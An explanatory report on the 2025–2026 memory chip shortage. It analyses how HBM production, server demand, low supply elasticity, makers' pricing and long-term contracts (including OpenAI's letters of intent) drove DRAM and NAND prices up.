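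HBM4 raises the trade ratio because it doubles the number of data connections per stack, which requires more vias and larger dies. Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, an automated summary of Micron's June 2025 earnings call, reports that the company expected a ratio above three for HBM4, moving towards four. A year later, Micron's Manish Bhatia said the ratio was more than three and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* lists the higher trade ratio among the reasons Micron's management expected its cost per bit of DRAM to rise.

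### What a growing HBM share does to supply

The trade ratio makes it possible to calculate how much memory the industry loses when makers move wafers to HBM:

total bits = W × b × [(1 − h) + h ÷ r]

*W* is the number of wafers, *b* the number of bits per wafer of conventional DRAM, *h* the share of wafers used for HBM, and *r* the trade ratio. The first term in the brackets represents conventional memory and the second represents HBM.

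In June 2026, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated that HBM at the three largest makers accounted for 18% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, and forecast 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026) reports similar figures from Samsung's Kim Taewoo, about 20% now and nearly 30% in 2027. The table applies the formula to TrendForce's shares, with a trade ratio of 3. An index of 100 represents the bits that the same wafers would provide if none went to HBM.

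| End of year | HBM share of wafers | Conventional bits | HBM bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| 2026 | 22% | 78 | 7.3 | 85.3 |
| 2027 | 30% | 70 | 10 | 80 |

The shift lowers conventional memory output by about 5% and total memory output by about 3% in 2026. In 2027, it would lower them by about 10% and 6%.

TrendForce also estimated HBM's share of bits, at 8%, 9% and 13% for the same three dates. Solving the formula for *r* gives a trade ratio of 2.5 for 2025 and 2.9 for the next two years, slightly below Micron's figure. (Rounding in the shares alone could move these by about 0.2 either way.)

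HBM4 could reduce the supply of conventional memory even if AI companies don't need any more HBM. If an HBM bit took four times as much wafer capacity as a conventional bit, instead of three times, making the same number of HBM bits would raise HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 29% and cut conventional output by about 9%.

This analysis holds *W* and *b* constant, but both grow in practice. Counterpoint expected the major memory makers to increase production by about 7.5% a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Digital Today. If that figure counts every bit of DRAM, including HBM, the formula implies that conventional output grew by about 5% in 2026, compared with about 11% if HBM's share had not changed.

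### Did HBM cause the shortage?

A 5% loss of conventional supply to HBM is too small to explain the shortage, although many accounts call HBM the main cause. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Here's why HBM is coming for your PC's RAM* called it the main pressure point in December 2025.

Memory makers' stocks fell from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks in October 2025, according to TrendForce figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In less than a year, buyers therefore took about 12 weeks' worth more memory than the makers produced. Moving a few percent of wafers to HBM couldn't have drained stocks that much, so demand for DRAM must also have risen sharply.

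Much of the new demand came from ordinary server memory. TrendForce expected demand for server DRAM to grow by more than 20% in 2026, according to a report summary at GII Research, while server shipments would rise only about 4%, so each new server would need about 15% more memory. Gartner's Pant (2026) estimated in *Forecast* that servers would take 38% of all DRAM bits in 2026. Growth of 20% in that segment adds about 6% to total demand, compared with the 5% of conventional supply that HBM took away. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different firms, which may define server memory differently.

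As AI companies moved from training models to running them, cloud providers started building more ordinary servers alongside their AI servers. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reported that cloud providers had been buying HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest server modules, and now wanted server modules of many sizes. Even Nvidia has struggled to get conventional memory. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* estimated that the main suppliers could meet only about 60% of Nvidia's needs for LPDDR, and Nvidia responded by fitting smaller memory modules to its Vera Rubin boards.

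Prices also suggest that the shortage was not confined to HBM, whose price should otherwise have risen first. In October 2025, while DDR5 prices were climbing steeply, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that HBM prices would fall in 2026 because three makers were competing to sell HBM3E and buyers already had plenty in stock.

HBM still made the shortage considerably worse. Pant put the 2026 gap between supply and demand at 6.3%, enough to more than double the average price of DRAM. A 3% loss of total bits is about half of that gap. When the gap is so small relative to the market, the shortage can depend on both HBM and server DRAM, and AI data centers drive much of the growth in each. If HBM reaches 30% of wafers in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, it will account for more of the shortage than it has so far.

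### Profit per wafer

Memory makers are short of wafers, so they give priority to the products that earn the most per wafer. Revenue per wafer is the price per bit multiplied by the number of good bits. A wafer of HBM has about a third as many good bits as a wafer of DDR5, so HBM has to sell for about three times the price per bit to bring in the same revenue, and for somewhat more to cover the extra processing and stacking.

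TrendForce estimated that HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. At a trade ratio of 3, meaning that a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM3E as of DDR5, HBM3E would bring in at least a third more revenue per wafer, which gave makers good reason to move production lines to HBM.

The advantage disappeared within a year because buyers and makers negotiate HBM prices once a year but most DDR5 prices every quarter. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), Nvidia opened talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and early prices were well below 2025 prices. Then the shortage began, and DDR5 prices rose month after month. In October, TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in the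 first quarter of 2026. Its June 2026 analysis found that, in that quarter, a wafer made into 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM.

A rough calculation supports the timing. TrendForce put the average HBM price for 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit, as Sean (2026) reported in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. If a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM, the two products earn the same revenue per wafer when DDR5 sells for 56 cents per gigabit. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $8.70 in October 2025, or 54 cents per gigabit, and it then rose steeply.

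TrendForce reported that by December 2025 some memory makers were moving capacity from HBM back to DDR5. This reduced the supply of HBM while orders for GPUs and other AI accelerators were rising, so makers could renegotiate contracts they had signed at too low a price. TrendForce had expected HBM3E prices to fall in 2026 but now expected a slight rise.

The makers made the same argument in talks over 2027 prices, which had stalled by June 2026 because the makers wanted HBM to earn as much revenue per wafer as conventional DRAM. TrendForce now forecasts that HBM will average $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, up 122%, with HBM4 selling for $3 to $5.50. Even that may be too low to match DRAM's revenue per wafer. Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, and HBM would need to sell for three times that, or $5.70.

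Makers plan to give HBM more wafers even though it earns less per wafer than ordinary memory. This is probably partly because HBM customers commit a year ahead, while nobody knows what DDR5 will cost at the end of 2027. HBM also helps to sell other memory, because accelerators need it to work and the servers built around them need large amounts of DDR5 and LPDDR. TrendForce expects makers to adjust the split according to the prices they get for HBM, so its 30% forecast depends partly on the outcome of the price talks.

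HBM and DDR5 compete for the same wafers, so each market affects the other. When PC and server makers bid up DDR5, HBM prices rise at the next annual negotiation, which makes AI accelerators more expensive. Memory makers also have less reason to produce DDR5 when AI companies pay more for HBM.

### Older memory and NAND

The same calculation has also led memory makers to shift away from older products. DDR3 and DDR4, the two generations before DDR5, are still used in cheap PCs, televisions, cars, factory equipment and network hardware. Their prices were low during the last slump, and Chinese makers such as CXMT added to the competition. *AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis*, a Reuters report published by ARY News, describes how this pushed Samsung and SK hynix to move faster towards products with higher margins. Micron was also winding down DDR4 and its low-power counterpart,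 LPDDR4, and was already seeing some shortages of both in June 2025, several months before the general shortage.

Retiring an old type of memory doesn't necessarily reduce the total supply of bits, because a line that moves from DDR4 to a newer product usually gets more bits from each wafer once its yields recover. But buyers can't easily switch to the newer product. A processor designed for DDR4 will not work with DDR5, and a manufacturer of medical or industrial equipment may have to redesign and recertify a product to change its memory. Fleischer (2026), in *How AI Broke the Memory Market*, warned designers of such equipment to expect long waits and unpredictable prices for DDR3, early DDR4 and SLC NAND, a durable older type of flash.

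The makers that stayed with older chips have gained as their rivals left. By July 2026 the boom had spread to these chips, and TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Sees Memory Market to Reach Record US$800B in 2026* (2026) described Taiwan's Nanya as a key beneficiary. High prices could also lead the big makers to keep old lines running longer, though the market research firm IDC (2026) found in June that they were still deliberately favoring HBM and their newest processes.

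NAND lost capacity in a similar way, although it has no trade ratio with HBM. DRAM and NAND are made by different processes but need the same kind of factory space, so a company that makes both can convert a building from one to the other. Samsung was shifting capacity at its Pyeongtaek site in South Korea towards DRAM in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers*. Fleischer cites estimates from the research firm Omdia that Samsung's NAND output fell from 4.9 million wafers in 2024 to 4.68 million in 2025, and SK hynix's from 1.9 million to 1.7 million, a combined drop of about 6%.

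NAND makers can offset such cuts more easily than DRAM makers because they add bits by stacking more layers of cells on each wafer, with more than 300 layers in the newest designs. This let the number of NAND bits sold rise 14% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, by Counterpoint's estimate. But demand rose much faster because AI companies were buying large solid-state drives to store models and conversation caches. The two Korean companies, which control more than half of the NAND market, had announced no new NAND capacity as of March 2026.

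## How the shortage drove up memory prices

Gartner estimated the 2026 gap between DRAM supply and demand at only 6.3%, yet by the third quarter the average price was more than four times its level a year earlier. Prices rose that much because makers had no spare capacity and almost no stock, and the largest buyers would pay nearly any price for memory.

### Why a small gap has a large effect

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which makers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut purchases in response to the same rise.

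Suppose that at the old price buyers want an amount *D* and makers supply a smaller amount *S*. If the price rises to *p* times its old level and both elasticities stay constant, buyers want D × p^(−e_d) and makers supply S × p^(e_s), where *e_d* and *e_s* are the elasticities of demand and supply. The price settles where the two amounts are equal:

p = (D ÷ S)^(1 ÷ (e_d + e_s))

The smaller the elasticities, the larger the exponent. The table gives the new price as a multiple of the old one.

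| Demand exceeds supply by | Elasticities add up to 0.5 | Add up to 0.2 | Add up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 2.49 | 6.19 |

Gartner expected a 6.3% gap to more than double the price, which would require the two elasticities to add up to less than about 0.09.

Demand falls so little when prices rise because the biggest buyers can't do without memory. An accelerator is useless without HBM, and a server won't start without DDR5. TrendForce estimated in August that the largest cloud providers would raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and spend 47% of the total on memory. Their memory spending in 2026 would then equal about 93% of their capital spending in 2025.

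Other buyers have to match these offers or go without. TrendForce (2025) observed in November 2025 that cloud providers' tolerance for high prices was pushing makers of other products to pay more to secure supply. Gartner estimates that servers take about 38% of DRAM. If servers still got all the DRAM they needed, a 6.3% shortfall across the whole market would cut everyone else's supply by about 10%.

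Some cloud providers economized a little by switching from server modules of 96 and 128 gigabytes to modules of 32 and 64, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). But cloud providers also bought more memory than they could use. A lack of CPUs delayed server assembly in the second quarter of 2026, so DRAM piled up at US cloud providers. They kept ordering because memory makers had warned them that supply would be tight in 2027.

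### What the 2026 figures imply

Counterpoint estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as high. TechRadar set this beside a 4% rise in shipments. Dividing 4.69 by 1.04 gives an average price about 4.5 times higher. The elasticity of supply is the logarithm of the change in quantity divided by the logarithm of the change in price:

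e_s = ln(1.04) ÷ ln(4.51) ≈ 0.03

These figures imply that a 1% rise in price increased supply by only 0.03%, but they cover different periods. Eastmoney's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元 同比大增369%* (2026) reports the 4% as growth over the previous quarter and the 369% as growth over a year. If shipments grew by 7.5% over the year, as Counterpoint expected production to, the price rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level and the elasticity of supply was about 0.05.

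The calculation is cleaner for NAND because Choi reports that revenue rose about 400% and bit volume rose 14% over the same year. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.4 times as high, and the elasticity of supply was about 0.09.

Even these tiny figures probably overstate how much makers responded to price, because some of the extra bits came from newer processes and added NAND layers that makers would have introduced even if prices hadn't risen. The result also depends on the period. Between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, NAND bits grew 6% and the average price 16%, which gives an elasticity of 0.39. This figure is higher because the price rose more slowly while output kept growing on a schedule set long before, not because makers became more responsive.

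The average price also depends on which products makers sell. SK hynix's average NAND price rose by more than 20% in the third quarter while the number of bits it sold barely changed, partly because it sold more of its expensive server drives. Some of the fourfold rise in NAND prices therefore comes from a shift toward more expensive products.

In DRAM, by contrast, the product mix held the average price down, because buyers and makers had fixed most HBM prices a year ahead. *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that revenue rose 500% for DDR memory and nearly 400% for LPDDR, while HBM revenue not quite doubled. If revenue from everything except HBM grew about 5.5-fold, HBM's share of the total fell from roughly 23% to 10%. In the second quarter, HBM was even cheaper than a year earlier, GamesBeat reported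 from Counterpoint's data. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which product mix doesn't affect, rose 5.5-fold between October 2025 and September 2026.

### Contract prices since mid-2025

Memory stocks were low when prices began to rise. In the summer of 2025, companies unsure about US tariffs cut the orders they normally place to keep a reserve, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis from the investment research firm Contrary Research. Sandisk raised its flash prices by 10% in early September, and within about two weeks Micron raised its prices by 30%.

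Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose much more in the fourth quarter of 2025 than TrendForce first forecast. In September it expected an increase of 8–13%. It raised the forecast to 18–23% in October and to 45–50% on November 26. Prices ultimately rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*.

Low elasticity makes such mistakes hard to avoid. If the supply and demand elasticities add up to 0.1, a forecaster who misjudges demand by 3% relative to supply gets the price wrong by about a third, roughly the gap between TrendForce's first and last forecasts. Hwang (2025), a research director at Counterpoint, also forecast too small an increase, predicting in December 2025 that DRAM prices would rise another 15–20% in the first quarter of 2026. By TrendForce's measure, conventional DRAM contract prices rose 93–98%.

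| Quarter | DRAM revenue (TrendForce) | Change from previous quarter | Rise in conventional DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% | |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81% | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% | sharp rise |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% | 13–18% (July forecast) |
| Q4 2026 | | | 10–15% (December forecast) |

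Contract prices nearly tripled in the two quarters from October 2025 to March 2026. Makers' revenue rose more slowly than contract prices at first because they were still delivering at older prices. In the fourth quarter of 2025, average selling prices rose about 40% at Samsung, by a mid-20s percentage at SK hynix and about 17% at Micron. Micron had settled its contracts earlier than the Korean companies, before prices rose sharply.

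Prices rose most steeply in the first quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) again attributed the increase to cloud providers' purchases for general-purpose servers. The rise in the second quarter was nearly as steep. Evertiq reported that contract prices rose sharply and that supply was still growing more slowly than demand.

Price increases slowed in the summer. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast in July that contract prices would rise 13–18% for conventional DRAM and 10–15% for NAND. Phone and PC makers could hardly pay more, and several US cloud providers had signed multiyear agreements that limited what they would pay. TrendForce expected further increases to apply to customers without such agreements and to purchases beyond the agreed amounts.

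Evertiq reported that in the third quarter, North American cloud providers ordered extra server modules after closing their long-term agreements, and that these orders were the main reason contract prices rose. SK hynix's price increases had trailed its rivals' because of its long-term contracts, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*, but it now raised prices fastest of the three leading makers. Its DRAM revenue grew 43% in the quarter. Revenue grew even faster at smaller makers of older chips. Nanya's rose 60%, and PSMC of Taiwan's revenue from its own DRAM rose 74%.

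TrendForce expects slightly smaller price increases in the fourth quarter. Price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, phone and PC makers are close to the highest prices they can absorb, and memory makers are shipping more bits.

DDR5 chips sold for $3 per gigabit in September, so even a slower quarterly rise of 10–15% would add 30 to 45 cents. That is at least as much as the entire price before the shortage. Hwang told clients in October that DRAM used to sell for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, TechRadar reported.

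DDR4 memory has become as expensive as the newer DDR5. In October the benchmark 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reached a record $27.50, or $3.44 per gigabit, more than DDR5 had cost per gigabit the month before. The benchmark NAND chip stayed at $30.61 that month, after 21 months of increases. Peter Shu, who chairs the Taiwanese module maker Transcend, expects DRAM and NAND prices to level off without falling much. In November, TrendForce expected DRAM prices to start rising faster again in early 2027.

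### Spot and retail prices

Spot prices rose earlier and faster than contract prices, which change only with each quarterly negotiation. Burch reports that DDR5 spot prices rose 600%, to seven times their earlier level, in the six months to February 2026. Contract prices roughly tripled over the fourth and first quarters combined. In a shortage, makers also serve contract customers first, so the buyers they turned away had to compete for the small lots left in the spot market. According to Burch, Samsung stopped quoting DDR5 prices in November 2025 because it couldn't promise any supply beyond its existing contracts.

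Retail prices followed more slowly because shops were still selling stock they had bought at the old prices, and because the price of a module also covers its circuit board, assembly and the seller's margin, which the shortage didn't affect. Even so, a pair of DDR5 modules totaling 32 gigabytes more than doubled in price between July and the end of 2025. These factors soon stopped limiting the increase. At contract prices, the sixteen 16-gigabit chips in such a kit cost $139 in October 2025 and $768 in September 2026.

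Spot prices tend to stall before contract prices do because the two markets serve different customers. Cloud providers buy directly from the makers. Much of the spot market supplies companies that assemble memory modules, drives and cards for households and small PC builders, who stop buying when prices get too high. In July, when makers were still raising prices for server memory, TrendForce reported that module makers were buying little NAND because they couldn't pass the cost on to people buying USB sticks and memory cards. Traders who stocked up while prices were climbing also have a reason to sell once they expect prices to stop rising, which adds to the supply.

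A flat spot price is weak evidence that the shortage is ending. It shows that households won't pay more, but contract prices for server memory can keep rising for several quarters afterward. The spot price is a better guide in a normal slump, because all buyers cut back at about the same time.

### Profits and Korean exports

When memory makers sell about the same number of bits at several times the price, nearly all of the extra revenue is profit. The cost of making a bit even fell, according to TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026). TrendForce estimates that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took in about $168 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, $130 billion more than a year earlier.

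Samsung reported an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won for the quarter, about $80 billion and a company record. The shortage helped its memory sales but hurt its phone division, which has to buy memory and made a loss. 박 reported that the Chinese maker CXMT had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, up 613% on a year earlier, and a gross margin of 89.5%. CXMT attributed the results to the worldwide shortage, higher prices, larger volumes and lower production costs.

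In April TechInsights projected that DRAM makers would earn $1.6 trillion in operating income on $2 trillion of revenue from 2026 to 2028, an operating margin of 80%. By the middle of the year, it projected about $1.7 trillion for the three largest makers alone. Both projections assume that prices will stay high for much longer than in past booms.

The boom has also reshaped South Korea's trade. The country's trade ministry reported semiconductor exports of $173.4 billion for 2025, a record at the time, and most of the price rise came after that year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Samsung and SK hynix together had DRAM revenue of $128 billion, up from $27 billion a year earlier. That is about three-quarters of the value of all Korean chip exports in 2025, though the comparison is rough because SK hynix makes some of its DRAM in China and some chips stay in Korea.

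### Are the makers holding back supply?

DRAM makers have fixed prices before. The US Department of Justice found that several of them colluded from 1999 to 2002 on the prices they charged large computer companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard. Samsung pleaded guilty and paid $300 million. Hynix, now SK hynix, paid $185 million, Germany's Infineon $160 million and Japan's Elpida $84 million. Micron escaped a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine makers a total of €331 million for similar conduct, and again spared Micron, which had reported the cartel.

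In 2018, near the top of the previous boom, American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, claiming that they had agreed to limit the growth of supply. A federal court dismissed the suit, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. All three companies had slowed supply growth at about the same time, but the court found that each might well have done so for its own reasons. US law forbids companies from agreeing to restrict supply, but allows them to make the same decision independently in response to the same market conditions.

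The current shortage has revived this suspicion. In July, Yu (2026) wrote in *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* that the price rises had made competition law a live issue for the industry. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that makers were still restricting shipments. Industry sources told Han that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for the next two or three quarters.

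That is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Counterpoint found that DRAM shipments grew 4% in the third quarter, and TrendForce expects them to grow again in the fourth. Han's sources may be describing the memory that reaches them rather than total output. A module maker can lose half its supply in a year of record DRAM production if chipmakers send those chips to data centers instead. TrendForce reported in July that chipmakers were moving capacity from PC memory to server memory, though they were still delivering what they had promised PC makers for 2026.

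Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". Shifting supply to those customers explains why households get less memory, but it doesn't show whether makers could produce more in total.

The clearest sign that memory makers deliberately limited supply is TrendForce's July report, which attributed rising prices for consumer DRAM, the kind used in televisions and set-top boxes, partly to "disciplined production cuts" by the leading makers. But makers have been abandoning these older products, and switching a production line from DDR4 to DDR5 doesn't necessarily reduce total output.

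In theory, a large memory maker can profit from holding back supply without any agreement with its rivals. Suppose the elasticities add up to 0.1 and Samsung, with 38% of the market, withholds 1% of the world's DRAM. It gives up 2.6% of its own sales, but the price rises by about 10.6%, so its revenue goes up by nearly 8%. This example exaggerates the gain because it treats all DRAM as one product and ignores contracts that fix prices. SK hynix and Micron have the same incentive, so one would expect high prices and slow output growth whether or not the three companies were colluding.

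Low elasticity gives makers an equally strong reason to fear building too much. In the same example, if supply exceeds demand by only about 5%, the price falls by roughly 40%. All three companies went through such a fall in 2022 and 2023. *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (Hutcheson, 2025), a TechInsights commentary, described the shortage as in some ways a classic reversal after the 2023 glut. Makers also learned from their production cuts during that slump that limiting output is profitable. DRAM revenue grew almost 30% in the last quarter of 2023 as prices and volumes recovered, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM Industry Sees Nearly 30% Revenue Growth in 4Q23*.

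Investigators can't distinguish collusion from caution using price data alone, so they would need other evidence. The most direct would be messages between the companies about output or prices, which decided the cases of the 2000s. Idle machines would also be evidence, because at $1.90 per gigabit a maker that left a working line unused would be giving up very profitable sales, though the example above shows that a company could decide to do this on its own. Investigators could also check inventories, since a company that withholds finished chips has to store them, and compare each company's internal forecasts with the factories it approved. A maker would struggle to defend a refusal to build if it expected strong demand and refused on the understanding that its rivals would do the same.

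Public evidence so far points mostly to scarcity. Suppliers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, and total output is growing. CXMT, which did not join the three leaders' production cuts after 2022, has nearly doubled its share of revenue in a year, but its entry has not brought prices down. This does not rule out an understanding among the three leaders not to build factories in 2023 and 2024, when the present shortage took shape, because stocks and current output are weak evidence of decisions made then.

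Burch instead accuses the buyers, suggesting that OpenAI might be cornering memory so that people can't run AI models on their own devices. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary deals with Samsung and SK hynix for as many as 900,000 wafers a month, and Burch calculates that its planned data centers need less than 30% of that. The calculation is weak because it assumes OpenAI is already buying 900,000 wafers a month. A South Korean presidential adviser described that figure as an order sought for 2029, and Burch estimates that Samsung and SK hynix together could process only about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026. Burch offers no direct evidence for OpenAI's alleged motive.

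The deals could still have raised prices without any such plan. When one customer announces it wants a quantity equal to more than two-thirds of two makers' current capacity, other buyers have reason to order early. With stocks nearly gone and elasticities this low, a few percent more orders would have been enough to raise prices.

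## Long-term contracts and who gets the supply

Since late 2025, memory makers have had orders for far more chips than they can produce, and they have favored the biggest buyers. In 2026 they also began signing contracts that will commit roughly half of the industry's output for years, which leaves less for everyone who buys by the quarter or by the day.

### How makers ration memory

Cloud providers get memory chips first. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had placed open-ended orders with memory makers for as much as they could supply, at any price. Phone makers can't make the same offer because they have to sell their phones at a price people will pay.

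Large device makers still negotiate contracts each quarter, and some have enough cash to build up stocks. Lenovo said in November 2025 that it held about 50% more memory than normal. Companies that assemble memory modules get lower priority. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) linked their tighter supply to memory makers' new long-term agreements and expected the shortage to worsen in 2027.

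Small device firms may have to pay for memory long before they receive it. In February 2026 the chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs controller chips for flash drives, said that at least one manufacturer wanted three years' payment upfront in cash. Suppose a router company needs $10 million of memory a year and has to pay $30 million at the start. On average it pays a year and a half before the chips arrive. If it borrows at 12% a year, interest adds about 18% to the cost. Many small firms couldn't borrow $30 million at all. A cloud provider borrowing at 5% would pay less than 8% extra.

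Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks data centers should get more of the supply. In a podcast in late October 2026, he called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* summarizes his argument that memory in a PC is often underused, while a data center can share its memory among many workloads. Altman has a point about PCs, which are idle for most of the day, but data centers waste memory too. In the second quarter of 2026, DRAM sat unused at US cloud providers.

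### OpenAI's letters of intent

Many accounts of the shortage include the claim that OpenAI has taken 40% of the world's DRAM. It dates to October 1, 2025, when Altman met South Korea's president and the chairmen of Samsung and SK Group in Seoul. Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that OpenAI is building with partners, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025).

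A letter of intent records that two companies plan to do business, but it usually leaves the price, quantity and delivery dates to a later contract. Until they sign that contract, neither company has to buy or deliver anything. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", but gave no price or purchase volume.

Other reports describe the same number differently. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project* attributes it to OpenAI's forecast of Stargate's needs. TrendForce describes it as Samsung's estimate of what OpenAI's demand could eventually reach. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore said that OpenAI could need as many as 900,000 wafers a month as Stargate expanded, more than double the world's HBM capacity at the time. In all three reports, the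 figure refers to possible future demand, not an order.

The 40% comes from dividing this future demand by current capacity. Tom's Hardware compared the 900,000 wafers with TechInsights' estimate that the world could process 2.07 million DRAM wafers a month. That is 43%, and the article put it at around 40%. A South Korean presidential adviser gave 2029 as the year for the order. If DRAM capacity grew by 8% a year, it would reach about 2.8 million wafers a month by then, and the share would fall to 32%.

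OpenAI's share of the world's memory could also be smaller than its share of wafers, because a wafer of HBM holds a third as many bits as a wafer of conventional DRAM. If OpenAI took all 900,000 wafers as HBM, it would receive the same number of bits as from 300,000 conventional wafers. The other 1.17 million wafers would supply everyone else, so OpenAI would have about 20% of the world's bits.

The reported value of the deal suggests a purchase much smaller than 900,000 wafers a month. IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, cited an estimate of more than 100 trillion won, or $71 billion, over four years. A wafer with about 1,200 good 16-gigabit DDR5 chips was worth roughly $10,000 at the October 2025 contract price. At that price, $71 billion would buy about 140,000 wafers a month for four years, less than a sixth of 900,000. Even if deliveries rose steadily from zero, they would reach only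 about 280,000 a month by the end of the four years. Prices have since risen more than fivefold, so the same money would now buy less than a fifth as many wafers.

*AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI "reportedly secured agreements" for up to 900,000 wafers a month, roughly 40% of global DRAM output. The 40% figure has spread as if it described a completed purchase. OpenAI can't have been using that much in 2026, because all servers together took only about 38% of the world's DRAM, by Gartner's estimate.

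OpenAI has changed its building plans since it signed the letters. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their data center in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts after failing to agree on financing. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* (2026) concluded, wrongly as it now appears, that the demand behind the letters was unraveling. In September, OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it lacked the capacity to serve them, and at the end of October Altman was back in South Korea.

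There Altman met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of its chip business, and had lunch with the chairman of SK Group. Neither company announced a new memory agreement, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. The number of wafers OpenAI has ordered or received under the letters is not public. TrendForce reported in September that Samsung was supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, which TSMC manufactures. OpenAI may have moved from the letters to a binding contract. In August Samsung said it was completing long-term agreements with five AI customers, and people in the industry believe OpenAI may be one of them.

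### The terms of the 2026 agreements

Memory makers had long-term agreements before the shortage, but these were weak commitments. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, told an investor forum in August 2026 that the old agreements lasted 12 months and, like a handshake, didn't oblige anyone to buy.

New long-term memory contracts usually last five years. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, compared Samsung's, SK hynix's and Micron's plans in August. Samsung extends its agreements by a year every year, so they always have about five years left. Micron's agreements are take-or-pay, meaning a customer pays for the volume it committed to whether or not it takes delivery. SK hynix gave its latest figures in October, and Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) also reported them.

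| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 5 big data center customers, 5 AI customers nearly done (August) | 14 customers (October) | 16 agreements (June) |
| Usual length | 5 years, extended yearly | 5 years | 5 years, 3 for carmakers |
| Output covered | Plans 60–70% of DRAM and NAND capacity | Over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND volume |
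| Price | Floor for standard products | Moves with the market within an agreed range | Floor and ceiling in the largest agreements |
| Security | Advance payments | Deposits | $22 billion in deposits and other commitments |

Micron has published the most detail about its long-term agreements, in a June 2026 call with investors transcribed in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Its first 16 agreements were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller companies from the car industry. The largest agreements cap the price of existing products at the market level of the second quarter of 2026. Micron expected long-term agreements to eventually cover half or more of its revenue. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a survey of the shortage written by the AI model Claude, reports that Micron had signed 26 agreements by November, covering 35% of its revenue through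 2030.

The price follows the market between the floor and the ceiling. Futurum reports that Micron's prices reset every quarter. Suppose a hypothetical contract has a floor of $1 per gigabit and a ceiling of $2. If the market price is $3, the customer pays $2 and saves a third. If the market price is $1.50, it pays $1.50. If the market price falls to 60 cents, it still pays $1, and a competitor without a contract pays 40% less. The customer gives up some of the benefit of a future glut in return for protection during the shortage.

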